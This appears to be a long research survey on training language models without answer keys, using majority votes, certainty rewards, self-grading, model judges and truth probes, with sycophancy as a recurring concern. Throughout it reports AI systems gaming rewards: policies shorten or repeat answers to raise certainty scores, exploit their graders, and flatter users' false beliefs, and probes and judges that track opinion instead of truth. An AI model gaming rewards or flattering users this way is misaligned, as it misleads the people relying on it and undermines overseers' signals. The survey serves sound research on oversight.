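He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small Alibaba model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority-vote answers matched or beat training on true answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy and the share of rewards that were correct fell. The team varied the randomness of sampling, the batch size, the penalty and the number of answers per question, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. With the most stable combination they found, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

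They compared five intrinsic rewards, which failed in different ways:

- Self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly.
- Sequence probability made the answers too short. If every token has a probability of 95%, an answer of 50 tokens scores about 0.077 and one of 100 tokens about 0.006, so leaving out half of the reasoning raises the reward almost thirteenfold.
- Token entropy and trajectory entropy average over the answer's length, which removes this particular incentive. But they led to repetition, since a model can predict a phrase it is repeating with near certainty.

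The team also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using trajectory entropy as the reward. The model's answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already favoured, whether or not that answer was correct.

Jin and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in programming. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 problems, using four certainty rewards in separate runs, and compared these with a run that used software tests as the reward. After 30 steps, the token-entropy run scored 16.6% on a programming benchmark, higher than the 15.4% the software-test run reached by step 100. All four certainty runs then levelled off or declined, and the self-certainty run had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

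Much of the decline occurred because the models largely stopped working through the problems. Between steps 10 and 100, the average length of their answers fell from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, compared with about 5,300 in the run with tests. Jin and colleagues also tried training with self-certainty first and then with tests, but found no significant benefit over using tests from the beginning.

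The early gains depend on the starting model. Zhang and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems using three certainty rewards. Most base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, improved for about 20 training steps and then declined. Instruction-tuned models, the kind people use as chatbots, gained little or got worse. The team then blended the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Blends with up to 15% of the tuned model still improved substantially, but a blend with 20% hardly improved.

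Zhang and colleagues attribute this to entropy. A base model spreads its probability widely, so sharpening has more to remove. This may explain the size of the early gain, but it doesn't predict how long the gain will last. In experiments by He and colleagues, base models collapsed sooner than versions with further training, despite having higher entropy. One of the further-trained versions kept the share of correct rewards above 80% throughout a run with majority voting on mathematics, but the same model collapsed in Jin's programming experiments, which rewarded certainty.

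### Where these rewards are useful

The number of training problems matters a great deal. He et al. trained a model for 600 steps on sets of different sizes, with majority voting as the reward. With 32 or 128 problems, the model remained stable, but with 512 or more, it learned to raise the reward without becoming more accurate. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did. Training on the small sets changed the model less, which may have protected its general ability.

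This makes the method suitable for *test-time training*, in which a developer adapts a model to the questions it has to answer. When He and colleagues trained on 40 competition problems without their answers, accuracy rose on those problems and on a different competition, and both gains lasted. Someone with a fixed set of hard questions and a model that is often right could reasonably use majority voting in this way.

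Some of the gains are harder to explain. He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct, yet accuracy still improved on two competitions. They also trained on single problems for which the most highly rewarded answer was usually wrong, and two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. This second result is weaker evidence of general transfer than it looks, because the same two problems had already improved when the model trained on them directly. Almost any sharpening may help with those problems.

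Newer methods try to preserve the early gain. In one of Lu and colleagues' runs, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80 while accuracy fell from 73% to zero. Their alternative, Selective Internal Feedback, sorts each answer's tokens by certainty and compares answers at ten levels, from the most certain tokens to the least. An answer beats another if it is more certain on at least eight of the ten levels, and earns a reward if it beats at least three-quarters of its competitors. The method excludes answers of fewer than 550 tokens from training, which removes one incentive to stop reasoning early.

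Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, reward answers that would change the model's parameters only slightly if it trained on them. The raw score favours long answers, so they multiply by the square root of the length to correct it. Without the correction, answers grew much longer and accuracy collapsed.

Lu and colleagues compared these methods on 12 tests of mathematics and science. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

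| Reward | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Average self-certainty | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| Gradient norm | 21.6 | 34.9 | 41.9 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Selective Internal Feedback | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| True answers | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

The figures for Selective Internal Feedback come from the end of training. For the other rewards, Lu and colleagues used the version of the model that scored best on a validation set, which a developer can identify only with some trusted answers. A method has a practical advantage if it doesn't require choosing so carefully when to stop training.

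Still, training lasted only 115 steps, none of the models had more than about 3 billion parameters, and Lu and colleagues offer no guarantee of stability. The method clearly outperformed plain self-certainty, which collapsed within that time, but He's most stable runs lasted far longer before they failed. On both Qwen models, the method also beat training on true answers. The more plausible explanation is that it brings out abilities the Qwen models already had, since the advantage disappeared on Llama and certainty seems unlikely to identify correct answers better than an answer key does.

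None of these methods adds outside information about which answers are correct. Comparing certainty at ten levels can filter out answers that are confident only in places, but a mistake made with consistent confidence will still get through. Correcting it requires outside information, such as a few trusted answers.

The timing of the collapse may help predict how much a model will gain from training on true answers. He and colleagues trained seven models with majority voting and recorded the step at which the share of right rewards fell below 1%. Models that lasted longer tended to gain more from training on true answers, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training. They say the test needs no answer key, but measuring the share of right rewards, as they define it, requires one.

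### Random rewards and what a higher score means

If training on wrong votes can raise a score, the gain isn't evidence that the votes were right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Training on true answers raised it by 29.1 points, so a random reward, which has a J of zero, produced almost three-quarters of that gain.

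Some of this may come from the training algorithm. GRPO limits how far a single update can change an answer's probability, and Shao and colleagues argue that this limit, known as *clipping*, favours behaviour that was already common. With random rewards, the direct effects of reward and punishment cancel out on average, but the bias from clipping remains. Qwen2.5-Math often reasoned by writing code, and its answers tended to be correct when it did. Random rewards made this behaviour more frequent. They often failed to help models from other families, in which such useful behaviour was less common.

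Another possible explanation is that the model had memorised benchmark problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) presented evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen many of the MATH-500 problems before, since it could often complete a problem from its opening words. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it can't have memorised, they found that accurate rewards helped and random ones did not. The two explanations are compatible, because sharpening could make both a useful habit and a memorised solution more likely.

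Uninformative rewards don't help in every setting, either. Gupta and Joshi include an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards on a chosen share of questions. One Qwen model still learned when they reversed 40%, but not when they reversed 50%, where right and wrong signals balance.

Formatting can also raise a score. Many benchmarks accept an answer only if the model presents it in the required way, for instance inside a box. Zhang and colleagues sorted a model's roughly 500 answers by whether the result was right and whether the format was. Before training, 260 answers were right in both respects, and another 31 had the right result in the wrong format. After 20 steps with a certainty reward, 288 were right in both respects, but only one more had the right result in the wrong format. The benchmark would record 28 more correct answers, although the number of right results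 had fallen from 291 to 289. By step 40, it had fallen further, to 261 according to the detailed counts. (Zhang and colleagues give 235 in their text, which appears to be the number of *wrong* answers.)

A higher benchmark score can therefore come from better formatting, a useful habit, a memorised solution or a reward that favours correct answers. To tell these apart, a developer can run the same training with random rewards and see how much of the gain remains. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains from true and random rewards differed by 7.7 points. Testing on new questions and with models from several families makes the comparison more reliable. A more direct test is to calculate J for the reward, especially on questions where the model's top answer is wrong.

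### When the model already favours the pleasing answer

The experiments above used mathematics and programming problems, in which no user expresses a belief, so their implications for sycophancy are inferred from how sharpening works.

Whether a majority-vote reward makes a model more accurate can depend on the model's earlier training. In the earlier example of a user with a false belief, training on approval raised the rate at which the model endorsed the belief from 30% to about 66%. If the developer then switched to a majority-vote reward that counted all endorsements as one answer and all corrections as another, two optimal updates at β = 1 would raise endorsement from 66% to 84% and then 93%. If the developer had used the same reward before training on approval, when most responses were corrections, endorsement would have fallen from 30% to 14% and then 5%.

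A certainty reward could have the same effect if training on approval also made the model more confident when it agrees with people. The user's opinion would then influence the reward even without a user rating, because the opinion is part of the prompt and can sway every answer the model compares.

Removing the user's opinion from the question before taking the vote may help. Co-Reward, a method described by He and colleagues, rewards an answer for matching the majority result on both the original question and a rephrased version. A developer could write the rephrased version to ask for the facts without mentioning what the user believes. If the model agrees with the user only under pressure, the neutral version would produce a correct majority. But if the model would give the false answer to anyone, both votes would confirm it.

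## Can a model reliably grade its own answers?

Asking a model the same question repeatedly and counting its answers can only confirm the answer it already favours. Grading a finished answer is a different task, and for some problems it is easier than producing one. A model may therefore be better at grading answers than at writing them, in which case its grades could reward correct answers that it can recognise but rarely produces.

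### Where checking is easier than answering

Finding a root of x³ − 6x² − 5x − 14 = 0 takes a search or a clever factorisation, but checking a proposed root only takes substitution. For example, 7 is a root because 343 − 294 − 35 − 14 = 0, whereas 6 gives −44 and is wrong. A model that can do this arithmetic can reject a wrong root even if it proposed that root with great confidence.

Suppose a model answers that a small railway station opened on 12 May 1874. The model can't check the date by calculation, so it has to grade the answer using the same memory that produced it. If that memory is wrong, the model will probably mark the wrong date as correct.

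Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this difference as the *generation–verification gap*. A model f answers a question many times, a grader g scores the answers, and the researchers keep those with high scores:

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = \text{accuracy of the answers that } g \text{ keeps} - \text{accuracy of all answers from } f$$

When f and g are the same model, the gap is roughly what the model can gain from one round of training on the answers it approves. For a yes-or-no grader, the gap on a single question follows from J. If a share c of the answers is correct and the grader accepts a share a of all answers, the accepted ones have an accuracy of c(1 − FN)/a. Subtracting c gives

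$$\text{gap} = \frac{c\,(1-c)\,J}{a}$$

A grader with a J of zero adds nothing. Even a perfect grader adds nothing if the model's answers to a question are all right or all wrong.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models and had each model grade its own answers. The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen-2 on trivia questions and 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles. The trivia gaps come from the better of two cut-off rules.

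| Model size (parameters) | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap (points) | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.79 | 2.1% | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.28 | 8.8% | 16.99 |

The trivia results fit the example of the railway station. On sudoku, self-grading almost tripled the largest model's accuracy but did nothing for the smaller ones, even though checking a completed grid only means looking for repeated numbers. A task that is easy to check in principle doesn't help a model that can't carry out the check. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training data contained examples of checked mathematics but few of checked sudoku.

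The gains also ran out quickly. On grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds of self-grading and retraining, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models also became less likely to find a correct answer at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues think the models may have failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones, as can also happen with majority voting.

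### Recognising a fact without being able to state it

The trivia results may be too pessimistic, because people often recognise a name they couldn't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) looked for the same effect in language models. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models consistently learned to judge statements of a fact before they could state it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to state the old ones, but their ability to judge them declined more slowly.

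Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right about 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When the researchers supplied a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones, which gives a J of 0.68. If these rates also held for the model's own answers, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%.

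They may well not hold, because the researchers chose the altered scores, whereas a model's own mistakes are by definition answers it finds plausible. Davidson and colleagues did not test training on self-graded answers. Song's small trivia gaps do come from models that graded their own answers, but those models were older and mostly smaller. Recognition also has a lower limit. For lottery numbers, which few web pages repeat, the models did not become reliable at both tasks for any year.

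Models can also grade poorly when facts change. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer to an old question, the models switched to giving the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. Such a grader would reward outdated answers along with current ones.

### Judges without a reference answer

Researchers call a language model that grades answers a *model judge*. Without a reference answer, the judge can use only the question, the response and what it learned in training. The dataset for *No Free Labels*, a paper on the limits of model judges without human grounding, includes a question that requires comparing three methods a company can use to report its ownership of another. A judge that doesn't understand these methods can tell whether a response is clear and consistent, but not whether it describes the methods correctly.

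In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested such judges on problems in mathematics, factual knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each judge reasoned about a problem and a proposed solution, then gave a verdict, which the researchers checked against the known answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of the problems but only 0.6% in the easiest quarter. This suggests that judges grade best on problems they could have solved themselves. With a false negative rate (FN) of 0.49, J can't be higher than 0.51, even if the judge never accepts a wrong answer.

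Judges can also be too generous. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. Extra reasoning doesn't reliably correct this. In experiments by Davidson and colleagues, it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements, but it reduced this bias in Google's Gemini 3 models. Some graders are too strict instead. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The researchers had made those wrong answers artificially, so the 2.0% may not apply to mistakes a model makes on its own.

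A user's objection can also sway a judge. The reward models Shapira and colleagues tested also grade without a reference answer, and on a substantial minority of prompts they favoured replies that gave in to the user's challenge or suggestion. Hiding the user's opinion from the judge can reduce this effect, but it won't correct a mistake the judge would also make.

### Do judges favour their own text?

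*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research that found LLM judges can recognise text they wrote and tend to prefer it. Later work links this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, so judges can also prefer familiar text from other models.

DeShong and colleagues looked for such favouritism in five judges that scored the feedback two small models gave to dental hygiene students. They compared each judge's preference between the models with that of a control judge from a different family. None of the five met their criterion for favouring its own family or the source of the training data. But the test covered only two models and 200 scenarios, and no dental expert graded the responses, so it can't rule out smaller biases or ones that all the judges share. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark that scores responses against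 experts' criteria, treats favouritism towards particular companies' models as a real problem, but reports a way to limit it to 1% across three models.

When a model judges only its own answers in GRPO, any self-preference that raises every score equally cancels out. A preference for familiar text would still affect the rewards, because some answers are more typical of the model than others. The grader would then reward answers that the model already gives high probability, much as a certainty reward does.

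### Better answers are harder to grade

As training improves the policy, its answers can become harder to grade. Gupta and Joshi report that in a study by Zhou and colleagues, a judge's ability to reject wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model that produced them became stronger, so the false positive rate (FP) rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Song and colleagues also found that the gap shrinks when the answering model grows but the grader stays the same, which they attribute to errors becoming harder to detect.

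Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers in both cases, so that J falls from 0.58 for the weaker model to 0.07 for the stronger one. If 40% of the weaker model's answers are correct, keeping only those the judge accepts produces a training set that is 65% correct. If 90% of the stronger model's answers are correct, the same filter produces a training set that is only 90.7% correct. Part of the difference is that the stronger model has less room to improve. Song and colleagues correct for this by dividing the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible. By that measure, the judge achieves 42% of the possible improvement for the weaker model and 7% for the stronger one.

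These results compare different models, not stages of one model's training, so the decline during training could be smaller or larger. The grader may improve along with the policy. Song and colleagues found that larger models achieve a larger share of the possible gain when they grade their own answers, provided the grading method is stable.

### Why nine judges can count as two

If one judge is unreliable, a developer can ask several and take a vote. This works well when the judges make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Kohli measured the overlap among nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Between two judges, errors had an average correlation of 0.391, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that the judges always fail together. For k judges whose errors all have the same correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges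 that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because the formula gives at most 1/ρ, or about 2.56 independent judges here. Choosing judges with less similar errors helps more. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, so by the same formula the least similar pair is worth 1.72 independent judges and the most similar pair is worth 1.25.

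All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, or 5.1% of the total. If their errors had been independent, they would all have failed on fewer than one item. In about half of the mistakes on those 51 items, the judge chose the label "contradiction" where it didn't apply, which suggests a shared tendency rather than chance. Davidson and colleagues found similar overlap between GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on stock-market data. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as chance would predict.

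Statistical methods can give less weight to judges that make similar errors. Gupta and Joshi report mixed results from two studies. In Kohli's study, such methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. In the other, a different method beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Neither study tested its methods in reinforcement learning.

A single model can also grade answers in more than one way. Song and colleagues asked models for the probability that an answer was correct, a yes-or-no verdict with reasons, and a score with reasons. For the largest Qwen-2 model, the three methods gave gaps of 2.4, 2.5 and 2.1 points on grade-school mathematics, and keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.7. Some grading mistakes therefore come from how the developer asks for the verdict. Combining methods can partly cancel these mistakes, but not those caused by a false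 belief that affects every method.

### Self-grading on arithmetic puzzles

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports one of the more encouraging experiments. He and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 base models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target, such as using 3, 5 and 8 to make 25 with (8 − 3) × 5. The model wrote an expression, then answered a second prompt asking whether the expression was valid, and its verdict determined the reward. For comparison, the team also trained the same models with a certainty reward and with a program that computed the correct verdict.

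Self-grading led to much higher accuracy on 1,000 separate puzzles than the certainty reward did. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, which He and colleagues interpret as the policy trying to exploit the grader. Verdict accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%. The share of correct solutions rose throughout.

The rising share of correct solutions is stronger evidence than the grader's accuracy, because accuracy above 50% doesn't necessarily mean the verdicts are informative. If 80% of solutions are correct, a grader that accepts everything is right 80% of the time but has a J of zero. The paper also doesn't explicitly state that only the comparison run received rewards from the program, which it mentions under "reward score computation".

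Whether the smaller base model learned depended on the wording of the grading prompt. It failed to learn with a prompt that listed four conditions for a valid solution, but learned with one that told it to reject empty or malformed expressions at once, forbade it to look for its own solution, and then went through the remaining checks. A version that had already learned to follow instructions succeeded with both prompts, improving from just over 60% to more than 80%.

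He and colleagues classify self-verification as an external reward because arithmetic determines whether an expression reaches the target. But the model does the arithmetic itself, and nothing outside it corrects a miscalculation. The reward needed no labelled solutions, but people supplied the list of checks, and few subjects allow such a complete list.

Written principles give a model similar guidance for less exact tasks. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model criticises its own answer against these principles, revises it, and then trains on the revised version. A principle against endorsing false claims could reduce sycophancy when the model already recognises that a claim is false. But the principle doesn't supply facts, so a model that has the wrong date for the railway station can follow it and still leave the mistake in place.

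### Training a model to grade proofs

A written proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, and a correct conclusion can rest on a faulty argument. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) therefore describes a model that both writes proofs and grades them. Its training combines several stages:

1. A grader, which the company calls a verifier, learns to find faults in proofs and judge their quality.
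2. A second check, *meta-verification*, examines whether the faults that the grader reports really exist. Without it, a grader could give a bad proof the low mark it deserves while inventing the reason.
3. The proof writer earns rewards for the quality of its proofs and learns to find and fix faults in its own reasoning before it submits a proof.
4. As the proofs become harder to grade, DeepSeek spends more computation on checking them and uses the resulting labels to train the grader further.

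The last stage addresses the problem Zhou and colleagues identified, because the grader keeps learning from the harder proofs that a better writer produces. DeepSeek alternates between improving proof writing and grading, and reports strong results on competition mathematics. But competition scores don't measure how often the grader is wrong, since a policy can improve as long as good proofs earn higher rewards on average.

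The grader first learns what a sound proof looks like from human labels, and only the later labelling is automatic. Because the model's verdicts apply a standard learned from people, they contain information that confidence and majority votes lack. That information becomes less reliable as new proofs differ more from the ones people labelled. If repeated checks by the same model overlook the same subtle error, the fourth stage will label the faulty proof as sound and train the next grader to accept it. Having people grade a sample of the newest proofs would reveal whether this is happening.

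## Do a model's internal activations show which answers are true?

Majority votes, confidence scores and self-grading all depend on a model's outputs, which training on approval can distort. Before it produces each word, a language model computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. If a pattern in them separated true statements from false ones regardless of what the model then wrote, a developer could use it to catch flattering falsehoods. Developers can search for such a pattern with a simple classifier called a *probe*.

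### How to train a probe

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector h, often with thousands of entries, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training the probe sets w and b and leaves the language model unchanged. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, proceed as follows:

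1. They take short statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, each with a label of true or false.
2. They run each statement through the model and record the vector at its last token, which can draw on all the earlier ones.
3. They choose the layer at which true and false statements lie furthest apart, relative to the spread within each group.
4. They fit the probe to some of the statements and test it on others.

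Studies of probes usually report the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and for a yes-or-no signal the AUROC equals (1 + J)/2. Bao and colleagues tried four kinds of probe on statements about animals, and all four reached 1.0. When they replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the same probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, so the pattern comes from the model's training rather than the probe.

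The pattern is less consistent in weaker models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on positive statements and tested them on negated versions of the same facts. With Meta's older Llama-2-7B, the probes did no better than chance on any of six topics. With the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, they beat chance on all six, though probes can do that and still make many errors.

A probe can only recover information that the model has, so it would probably not correct the wrong date in the railway station example. Probes could help most when a model has the right answer but gives another one because the user would prefer it.

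### Looking for truth without labels

Labelled probes depend on people who know which training statements are true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method designed to work without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

For each yes-or-no question, they write one version that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and record the activations for both. They subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises

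$$L = \left(p^+ + p^- - 1\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises the two probabilities for not adding up to 1. A probe could avoid this penalty by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertain answers. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for a bias towards one of the two labels, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained with labels were right 83.7% of the time. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This misled only one of their models. The accuracy of that model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on it rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

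However, swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ doesn't change the loss, so CCS can sort answers into two groups without identifying which group is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used labels to pick the more accurate assignment, but they also describe a way to choose without labels.

A more serious problem is that other features besides truth also reverse when "Yes" becomes "No". Suppose every prompt states the user's opinion. A probe that gives 1 to the answer the user favours and 0 to the other has a loss of zero, as does a perfect truth probe. Which of the two CCS finds depends on each feature's *salience*, meaning how strongly it shows up in the activations. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Farquhar and colleagues in which CCS sorted statements by whether a character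 in the prompt agreed with them.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) also note, in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, that subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference, the last word, but that the next most salient difference may not be knowledge. They propose grouping similar pairs and subtracting a separate average for each group. Canavan and colleagues tried this on prompts that contained someone's opinion and found no appreciable improvement.

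### Labels that fit together

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method by Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, applies a similar idea to a model's predictions instead of its activations. It searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. For claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled claims}) - I$$

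where I counts contradictions and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without I, labelling every claim "true" would score well, because each label would be easy to guess from the rest.

Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds up the set gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, or returns to an old one, and takes the label that the model considers most likely given the others.
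3. If this creates a contradiction, such as two different answers to one question both marked true, it chooses the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often for larger falls and later in the search.

A developer can then train the model on the resulting labels. With Llama 3 models, this worked as well as training on correct labels for common misconceptions and for solutions to school mathematics problems. It worked better than training on crowd workers' labels for judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues thought the results were suspiciously good, so they reran the experiments from files without labels, and one of the researchers replicated the findings with separate code.

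ICM also worked on a task that people do badly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, human annotators identified the man's post 60% of the time. ICM did so 80% of the time, as often as a model trained on correct labels.

Wen and colleagues then used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so they don't directly measure correctness.

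Wen and colleagues designed one test that ICM was meant to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model. ICM did no better than chance, because it can only find concepts that the model already associates with the task.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such successes. A coherent set of labels has a short description when length is measured by the pretrained model's probabilities, and preferring short descriptions guards against fitting noise. But the rule "true if the user said so" is also short. Labels that follow it would even pass ICM's test for contradictions, since a user who favours one answer rejects the others.

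### When someone's opinion is easier to find than the truth

Canavan and colleagues tested whether a stated opinion misleads these methods. They gave Llama 3.1 8B school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a standard collection, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. An altered version of the prompt added that the user was unsure but a professor had given a particular answer. That answer was picked at random from the two solutions, so it was right half the time.

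Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the team instead added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when the team changed the solution's tense, most stayed within 2 points. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

The average drop in accuracy understates the damage on questions where the professor's opinion is wrong. Suppose a method is normally right 85% of the time but follows the professor on 29% of questions, regardless of the truth. Its overall accuracy falls by 10 points, to 75%. Its accuracy rises to 89% when the professor is right and falls to about 60% when the professor is wrong. Since half of the solutions are correct, J is about 0.79 in the first case and 0.21 in the second.

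A professor's answer is normally evidence, so a model that gives it some weight isn't necessarily being sycophantic. The experiment also tested a professor's opinion rather than the user's, and a user's opinion might mislead the methods more or less than a professor's. Even so, a signal for correcting sycophancy should stay accurate when someone in the prompt is wrong, and most of these methods became much less accurate.

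Two other datasets gave similar results without any artificial additions. In LIAR, a collection of political statements, the question in the prompt was whether each statement was factually correct. Almost every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. In a collection of online comments, the question was whether each comment was sexually explicit, and all methods but one produced labels that matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness.

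The methods included CCS and probes trained on easy labelled statements. Canavan and colleagues used a method that takes less compute instead of ICM, because earlier work had found it about as accurate. In this method, the model labels examples repeatedly, each time guided by its previous labels. ICM may well have the same weakness, but this experiment doesn't prove it.

### Unbalanced examples and unanswerable questions

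The benchmarks on which unsupervised methods do well usually contain similar numbers of true and false claims, but in practice a developer may have thousands of harmless examples and hardly any harmful ones. This kind of imbalance can be a problem for CCS. If every training claim is true, every version ending in "true" is correct and every version ending in "false" is incorrect, so subtracting each group's average can remove the difference the probe should find.

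Canavan and colleagues varied the proportion of correct solutions in the training set. CCS became significantly worse at recognising correct solutions when it was trained only on correct ones. To their surprise, it did as well or better when trained only on incorrect solutions as it did when trained on a balanced set.

The team also tested whether the methods could distinguish harmless sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training sequences were harmless, no method that used them scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger was unaffected by this imbalance. It scored 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 on the 8B model. All these scores may be too high, because 58% of the harmless sequences contained commands from a weaker model and none of the malicious ones did, so a classifier could use that difference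 without recognising malice.

A good method should give scores near the middle to claims that have no correct answer, such as political value judgements. Canavan and colleagues mixed such judgements with mathematics problems and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. A perfect result approaches 100%, and 50% means that the scores vary equally for both kinds of claim. Every method without labels for these tasks stayed below 60%, so the scores for political claims were almost as confident as those for mathematics. They concede that this mixture is unrealistic and that some methods only learned to tell the two datasets apart.

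They also tried two remedies:

- **Combining sources.** One probe trained on CCS's loss and on easy labelled statements at the same time. The unlabelled data should reveal which features are salient, and the labels should exclude the irrelevant ones.
- **Combining probes.** An ensemble averaged 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some would find the truth. Its weights came either from agreement among the probes or from their scores on the easy statements.

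Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither was reliable across the tests. For the political statements, every method except ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the activations produced labels that followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. Canavan and colleagues worry most that such failures would go unnoticed, because people turn to unsupervised methods when they have no answers to check them against.

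### Lie detectors and role-play

Labels define the target more clearly, but a probe can still learn something else that varies with them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. A model answered each question twice, truthfully as a normal assistant and falsely in character.

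A probe could separate these answers just by detecting whether the prompt described a character, so the researchers also placed both answers after the character prompt. Two further tests separate truth from another feature. In one, the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13. In the other, the correct answer to a sum breaks a formatting instruction that the wrong answer follows.

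The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for six of the earlier probes and a new one by von Klinski and colleagues. A probe with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rank falsehoods above truths.

| Where the probe's labels came from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Character's private belief | Formatting instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
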